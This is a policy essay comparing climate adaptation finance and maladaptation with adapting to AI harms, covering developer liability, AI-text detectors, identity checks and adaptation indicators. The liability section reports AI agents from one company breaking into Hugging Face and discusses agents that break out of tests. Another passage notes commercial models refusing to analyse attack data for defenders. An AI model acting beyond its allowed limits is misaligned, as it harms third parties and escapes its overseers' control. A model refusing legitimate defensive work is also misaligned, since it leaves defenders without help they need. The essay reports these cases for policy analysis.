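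Spending on AI capabilities is thousands of times greater than spending on adaptation. In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on data centres for AI. OpenAI's $25 billion equals about two weeks of that spending. The ratio suggests that the AI industry could pay for far more adaptation than it does, though it doesn't show what the right budget is, because data centres also produce things that people want.

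These totals miss two large kinds of adaptation. The first is corporate security. Firms already spend more than $200 billion a year on information security, according to the research company Gartner, and part of that now defends them against AI-assisted attacks. Like most of the private climate spending that Kommersant describes, it protects the companies that pay for it. The second is unemployment benefits and retraining, which will help people who lose work to AI, although no government reports them as AI policy. Governments in rich countries probably undercount their adaptation to AI, whereas climate donors tend to overcount adaptation by relabelling aid.

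Like the $300 billion climate goal, OpenAI's commitment covers two purposes with no set amount for each. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on resilience and three other areas. Its wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, so it will have the most to spend on resilience if the company sells a great deal of AI, and little if the company fails after doing harm. Anthropic's credits resemble loans counted at face value, because a credit worth $100 at list price costs the company less than that to provide and may create a paying customer. A credit can still be very useful to a maintainer of open-source software who couldn't otherwise afford the model.

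### Which obstacles recur for AI

The benefits of adapting to AI are less local than those of a sea wall. If someone repairs a flaw in software used worldwide, a clinic in Malawi is safer as soon as it installs the update. Such repairs are more like emissions cuts, in that everyone gains and each country would like somebody else to pay. But rich countries and companies use the same software, so they are more likely to fund these repairs than flood walls abroad. Backup systems, staff training and the work of installing updates remain local, and nobody in California gains much from funding them at a Malawian hospital.

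Defence is easier to fund where it can be sold. Banks will buy good security products, and AI companies will sell them. Public hospitals, election offices and schools often can't pay, and volunteers who maintain open-source software have no customers. Similarly, UNEP found that private money for climate adaptation goes to middle-income countries and commercial farming, while the poorest countries depend on public money for more than 90 percent of their adaptation.

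AI separates those who cause the harm from those who suffer it at least as much as climate change does. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable models. Other countries get some of the benefits and some of the attacks, but most of the tax revenue from the developers goes elsewhere, and they depend on foreign companies for access to the models. The companies Anthropic named as its first partners for Mythos Preview were overwhelmingly American. A power company in Ghana that uses these partners' software will benefit when they repair it, but it couldn't use the model to check systems it wrote itself.

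Countries that build no frontier AI are also in a weaker position than poor countries are in the climate talks, because no AI treaty obliges anyone to help them adapt. The climate convention obliges developed countries to help poor countries adapt. Donors have kept this promise badly, but it gives poor countries an argument and a yearly meeting where they can make it. Least developed countries receive 36 percent of international public adaptation finance, partly because the climate treaties recognise them as a group with special needs.

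The nearest thing to an adaptation fund for AI is a proposal from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, for a global fund to help developing countries build AI capacity. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 percent of one technology company's yearly revenue. The fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Its main aim is therefore to give poor countries more access to AI, which counts as diffusion in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme. Skilled people can also work on defence, but an adaptation fund would need to pay for routine work too, such as replacing a hospital's unsupported computers.

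### Developer liability

One way to make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause is to let the victims sue them. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

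A case like this avoids the main difficulty of climate liability, which is that carbon dioxide from one power station mixes with emissions from other sources, so no flood can be traced to it. The attack on Hugging Face came from a single company's agents and left detailed records. The court will still have to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and whether its precautions were reasonable.

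The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Liability can encourage both prevention and adaptation. Suppose a new model creates a 2 percent chance of a $500 million loss at other companies, and $4 million of repairs to their software would halve that chance. The repairs would cut the expected loss from $10 million to $5 million, so a developer liable for the whole loss would gain by paying for them. A developer that expects to bear only a tenth of the loss would save just $500,000, so it wouldn't pay. Liability would also raise the share of the harm that a lab bears in Commey's model of release decisions.

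Suing the developer works only if the developer can be found and can pay. OpenAI can be sued, but a small company whose freely downloadable model is used in an attack two years later may no longer exist. The damage from a very large disaster could exceed any company's assets, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst harms. Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary losses, though insurers would have little past data for setting prices.

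The SAFE AI Act's liability for a model's unintended actions fits agents that break out of a test. It fits less well when a criminal asks a model for phishing emails and gets them, since the model did what its user wanted. Holding developers responsible for every such crime would give them a strong reason to refuse legitimate requests, including those from security teams. A rule that held developers liable only when they failed to take reasonable precautions would be easier to defend.

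Liability may also discourage disclosure, because a company that expects to be sued has a reason to write less down and share less about accidents. Liability for AI therefore needs to be paired with mandatory incident reporting.

Even a well-designed liability rule mostly pays after the harm, so it resembles loss and damage funding more than adaptation finance. It also helps the poorest countries least. If a clinic in Malawi lost its records because of an American company's AI agent, it would have to sue in an American court, against lawyers it can't match, over a loss that is small by American standards.

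A charge on the industry like the one in New York's climate law would reach such places better. One percent of the $650 billion that the four companies planned to spend in 2026 is $6.5 billion, more than twice the target for Guterres's fund. The main obstacle, which climate finance has faced since Marrakesh, is that the country that collected the money would have to decide to spend it abroad. For the American companies, Congress would make that decision, and the United States was among the countries that pledged nothing to the Adaptation Fund in Antalya.

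## Adaptation that makes things worse

More money for adaptation helps only if it pays for measures that make people safer. Some measures make people less safe, which climate researchers call maladaptation. This is a different problem from overspending on measures that work.

### Failure and maladaptation

In *Maladaptation*, Barnett and O'Neill (2010) define the term as action meant, at least ostensibly, to reduce vulnerability to climate change, but that harms other systems, sectors or social groups or makes them more vulnerable. They list five ways this can happen and judge each relative to the alternatives. Their example is Melbourne, where, after a decade of low rainfall, the state government announced a desalination plant and a pipeline from the north of the state.

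| Type of maladaptation | What Barnett and O'Neill expected in Melbourne |
|---|---|
| Raises emissions | Running the plant would produce over 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, unless new renewable energy covered its needs |
| Burdens the most vulnerable | Water prices would rise by about 11 percent a year, which hurts poor households most |
| Has high opportunity costs | Treated wastewater could supply 42 percent more water than both projects for 60 percent of the cost |
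| Weakens the incentive to adapt | Households that had bought rainwater tanks and taken shorter showers would see less reason to save water |
| Narrows later choices | At least A$4.25 billion would go into works that are hard to change |

Adaptation can also simply fail. A sea wall that is too low wastes money but leaves the town otherwise no worse off. Schipper's *Maladaptation* (2020) contrasts this with sea walls in Fiji that stopped storm water from draining away and so left the people beside them more exposed. She puts ineffective adaptation in the middle of a spectrum, with maladaptation at one end. A measure can move along the spectrum, for instance if people trust the low wall and build houses behind it.

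Barnett and O'Neill's definition of maladaptation covers harm to other groups, while Schipper says the most accepted meaning is harm to the people a project was supposed to help, which she calls "rebounding vulnerability". She uses "shifting vulnerability" for harm to others, such as when farmers upstream take more water for irrigation and leave less for those downstream. In Peru, an adaptation project gave women small loans to start businesses, and domestic violence rose because men resented the women's success. Schipper thinks calling every such side effect maladaptation would make it harder to tell what makes people vulnerable to the climate.

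By that standard, high opportunity costs alone shouldn't count as maladaptation, because a measure can use resources poorly without putting anyone in more danger. It seems best to reserve the word for measures that raise risk, whether for the people they were meant to protect, for others or for later generations.

Judgements about whether an adaptation was a mistake can also change with the weather. Melbourne's desalination plant opened in 2012, after heavy rain had refilled the reservoirs, and supplied no water until 2017, but the city has drawn on it in several years since. Barnett and O'Neill also cited a plant in Santa Barbara, California, that had been unused since 1990. The city restarted it in 2017 during a long drought. Both plants now look more useful than they did in 2010, though recycling water might still have been cheaper.

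### How common it is and who bears the harm

The IPCC's 2022 *Summary for Policymakers* reports, with high confidence, that evidence of maladaptation has increased across many sectors and regions. Researchers have also been looking harder for the problem, so the increase doesn't show that a larger share of projects now backfire.

*Adaptation interventions and their effect on vulnerability in developing countries* (Eriksen, Schipper and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 34 studies of aid-funded projects after a request from Norway's development minister. Some projects reinforced existing vulnerability, some moved it elsewhere and some created new kinds. Nobody knows what proportion of adaptation is maladaptive. The review can't give a failure rate, because the reviewers started with projects they already knew and found others through keyword searches and reference lists. Even a better sample could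 miss lock-ins and trade-offs, which Reckien (2023) notes only appear later.

The reasons projects shift risk onto others are clearer. Many require participants to contribute land, time or labour, which the poorest people often lack. In São Tomé and Príncipe, projects helped only people who had land, and some small farmers ended up as casual labourers for larger landowners. Agencies also prefer places that are easy to reach and where they have worked before. A study of 27 donors in Malawi found that the neediest areas received proportionately less adaptation money. In Vietnam, dams and forest protection may reduce flooding in the lowlands, but they cut mountain peoples off from land and forests they rely on. In each case, the people who lost out had little say in the design.

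Eriksen and colleagues add that planners often apply the label "adaptation" to development projects they already wanted, and rarely ask who decides what counts as success. In one of the worst cases they describe, Mozambique's government moved poor communities in the Zambezi valley partly by threatening force and withdrawing schools and clinics, and adaptation money inadvertently supported this. The word "ostensibly" in Barnett and O'Neill's definition matters here, because the government may have wanted to move these people anyway.

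### Protection that draws people into danger

The American geographer Gilbert White wrote in 1945 that floods are acts of God, "but flood losses are largely acts of man". He had seen that when engineers protect a flood plain, people build on it. Researchers now call this the levee effect.

Suppose a flood plain holds $100 million of buildings and has a 5 percent chance each year of a flood that destroys them. The expected loss is $5 million a year. A levee that cuts the chance to 1 percent reduces the expected loss to $1 million. If people then build until the flood plain holds $500 million of buildings, the expected loss is back to $5 million, and a flood destroys five times as much. The levee may still be worthwhile, because the newcomers benefit from living there. But it does harm if they underestimate the danger or expect other people to pay for the damage.

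*Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looked for this pattern across the United States. After levee construction, urban expansion on the protected flood plains accelerated by 62 percent, compared with 29 percent in the surrounding counties. Some of the difference may arise because governments build levees where they expect growth. The effect has weakened since the 1970s, when the country expanded flood insurance and began buying out homes in dangerous places. So the levee effect is real, but other policies can probably limit it.

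Flood deaths can also rise when more people live behind a levee. Along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, some areas have had better flood protection than others since the 1960s. Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues found in a 2020 study that the better-protected areas had attracted more people and had higher death rates in the 2017 flood. Those death rates come from only one flood, and the IPCC has medium confidence that levees and similar structures, combined with early warnings, have saved lives in inland floods.

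Officials sometimes want development on the land that flood defences protect. The planning scholar Raymond Burby (2006) reports that 79 percent of the benefits the US Army Corps of Engineers counted to justify New Orleans's hurricane defences in the 1960s were to come from new building on the protected land. *Public Choice barriers to efficient climate adaptation* (Gawel, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) points out that building levees also brings work to local firms, which can win politicians votes whatever the levees do for safety.

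### Protection that adds to the hazard

Air conditioning is the standard example of adaptation that raises emissions. But Abajian and colleagues found that reduced heating outweighs the extra cooling, so changes in people's energy use in response to warming slightly reduce it overall. In their moderate-emissions scenario, the reduction by 2099 is 0.07°C, a little over half the reduction in their high-emissions scenario.

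In an earlier integrated assessment model, adaptation had the opposite effect, adding about 347 billion tonnes of emissions by 2099, which Abajian and colleagues convert to roughly 0.17°C of extra warming. That model includes effects on prices and investment but divides the world into just 17 regions. Abajian and colleagues use much finer data on how people have actually responded to hot and cold days, but leave out those wider economic effects. By either estimate, the feedback is small compared with the 4.27°C of total warming in their high-emissions scenario.

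The relevant figure for judging air conditioners, however, is the 0.06°C that extra electricity use adds, not the net figure, because people will burn less gas in milder winters whether or not anybody buys an air conditioner. That 0.06°C is about 1.4 percent of the total warming in that scenario. The estimate can't fully reflect how leaks of refrigerant gases differ between countries.

Abajian and colleagues estimate that the feedback is small, partly because they expect much of the world's population to remain too poor to use much more energy as temperatures rise. If these people become able to cool their homes, fewer of them will die from heat, but emissions will be higher unless the electricity is clean. The extra emissions are a reason to make power cleaner and air conditioners more efficient, but only a weak reason to oppose air conditioning.

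The effect on neighbours is easier to notice. Air conditioners pump heat out of buildings and into the street. *Anthropogenic heating of the urban environment due to air conditioning* (Salamanca, Georgescu and colleagues, 2014) simulated hot days in Phoenix, Arizona, and found that this waste heat raised night-time temperatures by more than 1°C in some places. People who can't afford an air conditioner then have hotter nights because their neighbours use one, which is an example of shifting vulnerability in Schipper's sense.

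### Protection that closes off other options

The IPCC says sea walls effectively reduce harm in the short term but can create lock-in and increase exposure in the long term unless they are part of a plan that allows for later change. The main alternative on some coasts is planned retreat, which means moving homes and services inland before the sea reaches them.

In theory, the money a town has already spent on a wall shouldn't affect its decision to retreat, because that money is gone either way. Lock-in comes mostly from development behind the wall. People build houses and roads there, the town comes to depend on the property taxes, and each new building makes retreat more expensive.

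Oregon provides unusually good evidence of how this creates opposition to retreat. The state generally lets owners of oceanfront land build sea walls or similar defences only if the land was already developed by 1977. *Estimating Option Values and Spillover Damages for Coastal Protection* (Dundas and Lewis, 2020) compared similar properties with and without this right, and found that it raised the price of vulnerable oceanfront properties by 13 to 22 percent. Owners who paid that premium would lose it if the state later chose retreat, so they have a reason to fight the change.

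Dundas and Lewis also found that having a protected neighbour lowered a property's value by about 8 percent if the property couldn't have its own defence, probably because walls can worsen erosion next door. Prices reflect what buyers believe about erosion, which may differ from the actual erosion. But if a wall does worsen erosion next door, the neighbour has a reason to demand one too.

Retreat can be maladaptive too. Schipper notes that fishers who move inland may be unable to watch over their boats, and the relocations in Mozambique show how governments can abuse the idea. A dense city that can afford to keep raising its wall may be right to stay where it is. Lock-in is most dangerous where people will eventually have to leave but the population keeps growing.

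### Whether insurance and state aid make households careless

Moral hazard in its original insurance sense is easier to test than the idea that adaptation crowds out emissions cuts, because researchers can check whether insured households still seal their cellars against floods. Germany is a good place to study this because flood insurance is voluntary and the state often helps victims after big floods.

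For *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures through panel data*, Hudson and Berghäuser (2023) interviewed 227 German households three times after they had suffered damage in the 2013 flood, with the last interview almost four years after the flood. They found no general sign that insurance made people careless. Insured households added more protection than uninsured ones, including 1.4 more medium-cost measures and 0.9 more high-cost ones.

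The gap shrank by nearly half for households that had already been insured at the previous interview. That could be a sign of complacency, but some slowdown is natural because a household can only seal its cellar once. Worry probably also leads people both to buy insurance and to protect their homes, which would hide any complacency that insurance caused. The survey recorded only new measures, so it would have missed a family that stopped keeping chemicals out of the cellar.

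State aid has a clearer effect, but only on insurance. *Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid* (Andor, Osberghaus and Simora, 2017) analysed 6,100 survey responses from German homeowners. In flood-prone areas, those who expected aid from the state or charities were about 9 percentage points less likely to have flood insurance. But across the whole sample, people who expected aid were about 5 points more likely to have at least one physical protection, such as a valve that stops sewage flowing back into the house.

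This difference makes sense, because German governments often give aid only to people without insurance. A household can therefore lose its aid by buying a policy, but not by fitting a valve. The results are correlations, and the one for insurance depends on perhaps 150 responses, since few homeowners in the sample lived in flood-prone areas and most of those didn't expect aid. But *An experimental study of charity hazard* supports the insurance result. In the 2019 experiment, government compensation reduced demand for flood insurance, whether the compensation was certain or only possible.

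Garbarino, Möhrle and colleagues (2024), in *Disaster Aid and Support for Mandatory Insurance*, surveyed about 8,000 people four months after the deadly floods of July 2021 and found that many Germans expected little aid. Support for compulsory flood insurance rose slightly among participants who were told that the government would cover up to 80 percent of uninsured damage, mainly because they thought insurance fairer than aid. Compulsory insurance would remove the temptation to rely on aid. It would also be more credible than a promise to stop helping, because governments find it hard to refuse flood victims, especially before an election. Gawel and colleagues note that Germany gave large-scale relief after the floods of 2002 and 2013, both election years, but not after those of 2006 and 2010, though those floods were also smaller.

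Insurance can do more harm on farms. Schipper describes research in which insured farmers switched from drought-resistant food crops to insured cash crops and lost touch with the neighbours they had relied on in bad years. Insurers could reduce this problem by also covering the drought-resistant crops, or by charging less to farmers who grow them. The evidence is little reason to withhold insurance or aid, but it does support checking which behaviour they reward.

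### AI defences that do harm

An AI defence is maladaptive if people adopt it as protection against AI but it raises the risk to its users or to others. A defence that merely misses an attack has failed but is not maladaptive.

Software that tries to detect AI-written text has harmed students. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them involving AI. The university said the figures were overstated, but also said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time she was applying for jobs, and her transcript showed withheld results. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

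Even an accurate detector can accuse many innocent people. Suppose it catches 80 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. The number of false accusations among 10,000 essays depends on how many students cheat:

| Essays written by AI | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of accused who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 55% |

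The share of flagged students who are honest also rises as cheats learn to disguise AI text, because the detector catches fewer cheats while flagging just as many honest students. Some groups may be wrongly flagged more often than others. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of essays by non-native speakers. Current detectors may do better. But punishing students because a detector flagged them fits two of Barnett and O'Neill's types of maladaptation, since it burdens already disadvantaged people and gives universities an excuse not to redesign their exams.

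Identity checks are a less settled case. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises so that they can prove online that they are human, not AI. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the project had collected Kenyans' biometric data unlawfully and ordered it to delete the data. That October the Philippine privacy regulator ordered it to stop collecting such data. World says it doesn't store iris images. There is no known case of criminals stealing its data, so the harm so far is a loss of privacy and of control over personal information. The worry is that if iris data were stolen, people couldn't change their irises as they would a password.

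A company that collects identity documents to stop AI impersonation could make impersonation easier if the documents are stolen, much as critics fear that air conditioners worsen the heat. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who attacked a contractor might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, which people had submitted in disputes about their age. Discord collected the documents to enforce age limits, not to defend against AI, but criminals can combine stolen identity photos with AI-generated video to impersonate people.

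Relying on a few AI companies for cyber defence could create lock-in. When commercial models refused to analyse the attack data from the Hugging Face break-in, the response team switched to a model it ran itself. A hospital without the expertise to do that would have had to wait. Customers can also lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to security. In February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over how the military could use its models.

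Shared defences can also fail everywhere at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airlines. The failure did not involve AI, but it shows that a widely used protective product can cause the kind of disruption its customers bought it to prevent. For now, dependence on AI companies seems more like a lock-in risk than proven maladaptation, because defenders who use the best models may well be safer overall.

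The Binance theft is harder to classify. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered that month, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the tool was the only new element in the attack.

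Whether this was maladaptation depends on why Binance had the tool. If the company used it to detect intruders or suspicious transfers, the case qualifies, because a defence gave the hackers a way in. If the company used it to save staff time, this was an ordinary risk of adopting AI, as with any new software that has access to valuable systems. Binance's ownership of the tool doesn't establish its purpose, so the theft shouldn't count as maladaptation without evidence that the tool was there for protection. Even with that evidence, it would matter whether the hackers could have succeeded without the tool, since Segal said the other steps needed no AI.

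### Safeguards for a hazard that changes quickly

The IPCC recommends planning that keeps options open and allows for the time adaptation takes. Some of the ways climate planners do this suit AI better than others.

A town can keep its flood defences reversible by putting up temporary barriers while it decides whether to build a wall. A hospital buying defences against AI risks can sign a one-year contract instead of a five-year one, and keep its records in a format that other products can read. An identity service can delete documents after checking them, since it can't recall them once they are stolen. This flexibility may cost more at first, but it is worth paying for when a different company may offer the best defence next year.

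London's flood defences are an example of staged decisions. Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, officials monitor sea level and other indicators and review the plan regularly, instead of fixing the height of every wall for the rest of the century. They intend to choose by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier, with the work due by about 2070. This works because the sea rises slowly enough for officials to have decades of warning.

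A staged plan is safe only if the warning leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace an old computer system and plans to start only when a leading developer announces a model that could break into it. If a comparable open model appears four to seven months later, which is how far open models have recently lagged in hacking ability, the hospital will be exposed for 11 to 14 months. Staged decisions therefore suit AI defences that take days or weeks, such as tightening access to sensitive files. The hospital has to begin slower work, such as replacing the system, before it knows exactly what it will face.

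That makes low-regret measures the best fit for slow work. The IPCC uses the term for options that bring net benefits both in the current climate and across a range of future ones. The equivalents for AI are mostly familiar security practices, such as installing updates quickly, confirming large payments by calling a known number, and keeping backups disconnected from the network. They won't help against every AI harm. Someone falsely accused of cheating, for example, needs a fair appeal instead. But a hospital that tests its offline backups can use them to recover from a ransomware attack, a faulty update or a flood in the server room.

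## How to tell whether adaptation is working

A government needs to know which defences work before it can drop the failing ones or expand the good ones. It is fairly easy to tell whether emissions cuts are working, but adaptation is harder to judge. After ten years of UN talks, countries are only starting to test a list of 59 indicators for it.

### Why adaptation has no common unit

Governments count emissions in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. A ton has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a Polish power station or a Brazilian truck, so anyone can add up the tons and compare totals from year to year. The unit is partly a convention. A ton of methane counts as about 28 tons of carbon dioxide because governments chose to compare the warming from each gas over 100 years, and over 20 years it would count as about 80. But governments all use the same convention, so their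 figures are comparable.

Adaptation protects things that are hard to add together, such as lives in a heatwave, a rice harvest or an old temple. Economists can convert them all into money, as the AD-DICE model does, but then one villa worth $2 million counts for twice as much as a hundred village houses worth $10,000 each. What matters also differs by place. The share of homes with air conditioning is a useful measure in Phoenix but not in Reykjavik. Young Lives' *Implementing the Global Goal on Adaptation for child-responsive climate action at COP31* (2026) quotes the COP30 decision's statement that adaptation is "context-specific".

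Even for one town and one hazard, adaptation's success is hard to measure because it consists of harm that did not happen. Suppose a river town loses $20 million in a two-metre flood, spends ten years improving its defences, and then loses $25 million in a three-metre flood. If the second flood would have cost $60 million without the improvements, they saved $35 million even though losses rose, but nobody can observe the $60 million. A neighbouring town that did nothing and had ten dry years would report no losses. Warming makes losses harder to compare over time because the floods of the 2030s will differ from those of the 2010s.

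Researchers can partly get around this by studying places that have had two similar disasters. In 2022, Heidi Kreibich and colleagues compared 45 such pairs of floods or droughts. Only two pairs had a second event that was more severe but did less damage: the Barcelona floods of 1995 and 2018, and the Danube floods of 2002 and 2013. This is good evidence that adaptation can work, but the method only works where similar disasters have happened twice, so it can't produce a yearly score for every country.

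Death totals are easier to produce but harder to interpret. Lancet Countdown's *Health evidence to inform adaptation discussions at COP31* (2026) links heat to a record 710,000 deaths worldwide in 2023, attributes 71.5 percent of them to climate change, and concludes that adaptation has not kept pace with the risk. That is a fair judgement of whether people are safe enough. But the figures don't estimate how many deaths adaptation prevented, so they don't show that existing heat warnings and cooling centres fail.

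### Four kinds of indicator

Because outcomes are so hard to measure, officials often count something earlier in the process. Suppose a town of 10,000 people sets up a flood warning system:

| Kind of indicator | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The town spends $2 million on river sensors and staff | The sensors may not work |
| Process | The council adopts a flood plan and holds a yearly drill | Nobody may follow the plan in a real flood |
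| Output | 9,000 residents receive warnings on their phones | They may ignore the warnings or have nowhere to go |
| Outcome | Fewer people die than in an earlier flood of the same depth | A comparable flood may not come for decades |

The first three can improve while the last gets worse. Along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, kilometres of levee would have shown steady progress in the areas that later had the higher death rates in 2017.

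Most climate indicators for health don't measure people's lives. Buse, Hawkes and Tanaka (2026), in *Counted out*, reviewed all 211 indicators in four global monitoring systems, including the new UN list, and found that 166 measure plans, systems and environments, and 45 measure people's lives. Only one of the 45 is broken down by sex or gender. The researchers' think tank, Global 50/50, works on gender equality in health, which explains that focus, but the same problem affects any group whose results an average can hide. A heat plan that protects office workers but not women working in the fields could still lower the national death rate.

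### From Article 7 to 59 indicators

Article 7 of the Paris Agreement set the Global Goal on Adaptation in 2015, which is to enhance adaptive capacity, strengthen resilience and reduce vulnerability. The treaty also set a goal for mitigation, holding warming well below 2°C, but the adaptation goal had no numerical target, baseline or deadline, so for eight years nobody could say whether the world was meeting it.

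At COP28 in 2023, governments adopted the UAE Framework for Global Climate Resilience, which divides the goal into 11 targets. Seven cover water, food, health, ecosystems, infrastructure, livelihoods and cultural heritage. The other four cover the stages of policy, which are assessing risks, planning, carrying out the plans and monitoring the results. Most targets have a 2030 deadline, but the wording is loose. The health target, for instance, calls for "significantly reducing" climate-related deaths and illness without giving a percentage.

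Governments then started a two-year programme to find indicators for the targets. Countries and organisations proposed more than 9,000 candidates. A group of 78 experts cut these to 490 by May 2025 and to 100 by September. At COP30 in Belém, the Brazilian presidency included a list of 59 indicators in the final text.

Many delegations were furious. Grupo Sur, a group of South American countries, objected that the 59 indicators were a new list. It said the presidency had not selected them from the experts' list and governments had not helped draft them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). In the closing session, Panama, Uruguay and others protested that the president had gavelled the decision through while their flags were up to object. The president suspended the session for more than an hour, then expressed regret and said the decision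 stood.

The French think tank IDDRI instead writes that the parties themselves renegotiated certain indicators at the end of the talks. Both accounts could be true if only some governments took part. In both accounts, diplomats rewrote technical definitions in the last days of a conference, which is a poor way to design indicators.

The result was a list of indicators without instructions for measuring them. An indicator of deaths from floods needs a definition of a flood death, a data source, a population to divide by and a starting year. *Next Steps for the Belem Adaptation Indicators* (2026), from the American climate policy institute C2ES, lists missing metadata (such as these definitions and data sources) and missing reporting methods among the obstacles. Lancet Countdown points out that the health indicators alone draw on death registration, disease surveillance, hospital records and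 emergency agencies. A country where many deaths go unregistered can't report the most important of these figures, however well it adapts.

The indicators also have two purposes that can conflict. *Promoting Effective Usage of the Belém Adaptation Indicators* (Kimura, 2026) examines how they could support both a global assessment and each country's own monitoring and learning. Countries have to use the same definitions to produce a global total, but a ministry in Mali needs definitions that suit its own circumstances. The Belém decision lets countries break down their figures by age, gender, disability and other categories "as appropriate", which helps the ministry but makes the totals less comparable.

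IIED's *From aspiration to application* (2026) recommends that governments start by piloting a small subset of the indicators. That seems sensible, though the choice of subset matters. OECD's *What was agreed in Belém and why does it matter?* (2026) suggests that some indicators for the four policy-stage targets are easier to test, such as those with a yes-or-no answer. Whether a country has an adaptation plan is a process indicator of this kind. If countries test only the easy indicators, the first results will show how many plans exist but little about whether anyone is safer.

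### What governments adopted in Antalya

COP31 had to decide who would write the missing instructions for the 59 indicators. UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation* (2026), a draft dated 19 November 2026, proposed that countries test the indicators voluntarily and report their experience by 31 August 2027. A technical task force would write a factsheet and voluntary guidance for each indicator, sort the indicators by how well developed their methods are, and finish by November 2027.

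The draft left open who would sit on the task force. Under two of its three options, governments would nominate all 26 experts through the UN's regional groups and the groups for the least developed countries and small islands. Under the third, governments would nominate 19 experts in the same way, and UN organisations and others outside government would recommend up to 11 more. The third option was clearly attractive after Belém, where diplomats had displaced the work of specialists, because governments would not choose all the experts.

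Chatterjee and Kung report that the presidency released new versions of the text in the early hours of 22 November, a few hours before the final session. The decision governments adopted that day kept the draft's two main elements. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that a task force will improve the indicators, drawing on voluntary testing by countries. Details that were in dispute on the 19th, especially the task force's membership, may have changed by then, so the draft is more reliable as evidence of what negotiators disagreed about than of what they finally agreed.

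### Why a full count may still have to wait until 2033

Just before the conference, the Hindustan Times' *At stake this COP31* (2026) warned that a full assessment of how the world is adapting could slip to 2033 if countries failed to launch the task force. The Paris Agreement requires a global stocktake, a review of collective progress, every five years. The first ended in 2023 and the second ends in 2028, so indicators that miss the second have to wait for the third in 2033.

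Governments launched the task force, but the schedule is still very tight. Countries report to the UN every two years, and their next reports are due at the end of December 2026, almost a year before the guidance. The following reports are due at the end of December 2028, weeks after the second stocktake ends. Countries can also submit data through other routes, such as national adaptation plans, but many will lack the staff to do so early.

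One set of figures also can't show progress. According to Hong, governments have agreed to review the indicators in 2029, so some definitions may change just after countries first use them. The 2028 stocktake will probably contain only a partial snapshot, with a proper count having to wait until 2033 even if the task force does everything on time. By then the main 2030 deadline in the UAE Framework will have passed.

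### How indicators became part of the fight over money

Adaptation indicators could reasonably include finance, since money is an input, but counting it implies that somebody should provide it. Rich countries disliked indicators that track the aid poor countries receive as a share of what they need, where a low figure implies criticism of donors. African negotiators objected to tracking the share of its own budget that a poor country spends on adaptation, which shifts the criticism to that country. Under the Belém decision, the indicators are voluntary and create no new financial obligations.

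The same dispute resumed in Antalya over the promise to triple adaptation finance. Carbon Brief's *COP31 draft text update 12 November* (2026) reports that the draft on the adaptation goal had options to omit finance, set the $120 billion target, or send the matter to a separate programme on climate finance. The EU, the UK and Norway wanted the baseline and delivery of the tripling discussed only in the finance talks, according to the *Week One Recap* by Power Shift Africa, which campaigns for African interests in the talks. The African Group asked for a separate agenda item and didn't get one. Power Shift Africa complained, "The tripling goal has no home."

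Grupo Sur proposed a common method for tracking adaptation finance, including money aligned with the UAE Framework's targets. With it, a country that missed its health target could show how little money had arrived for health. Donors might therefore prefer to keep finance and targets apart, though they can also fairly argue that negotiating the same issue in two rooms wastes time.

Donors are right that spending is weak evidence of safety. But without finance figures, nobody can tell whether a country missed a target because it lacked money or spent it badly.

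### Candidate measures for AI

No treaty sets a goal for adapting to AI, so nobody has had to agree on how to measure progress. Several existing statistics could be used, but they have much the same weaknesses as those used for climate adaptation.

The time an organisation takes to repair a known software flaw is easy to measure, but it means little unless it is compared with the time attackers take to exploit one. The security firm Mandiant estimated that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023. A hospital that cut its repair time from 40 days to 20 over that period would still have been worse off, because the gap in which attackers could get in would have grown from 8 days to 15.

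The most obvious indicator for DNA orders, the share that suppliers screen for dangerous sequences, can overstate how well screening works. In a 2024 test, a team that included the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them, although many of these companies had promised to screen orders. AI widens the gap between screening orders and stopping the dangerous ones. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. After updates, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

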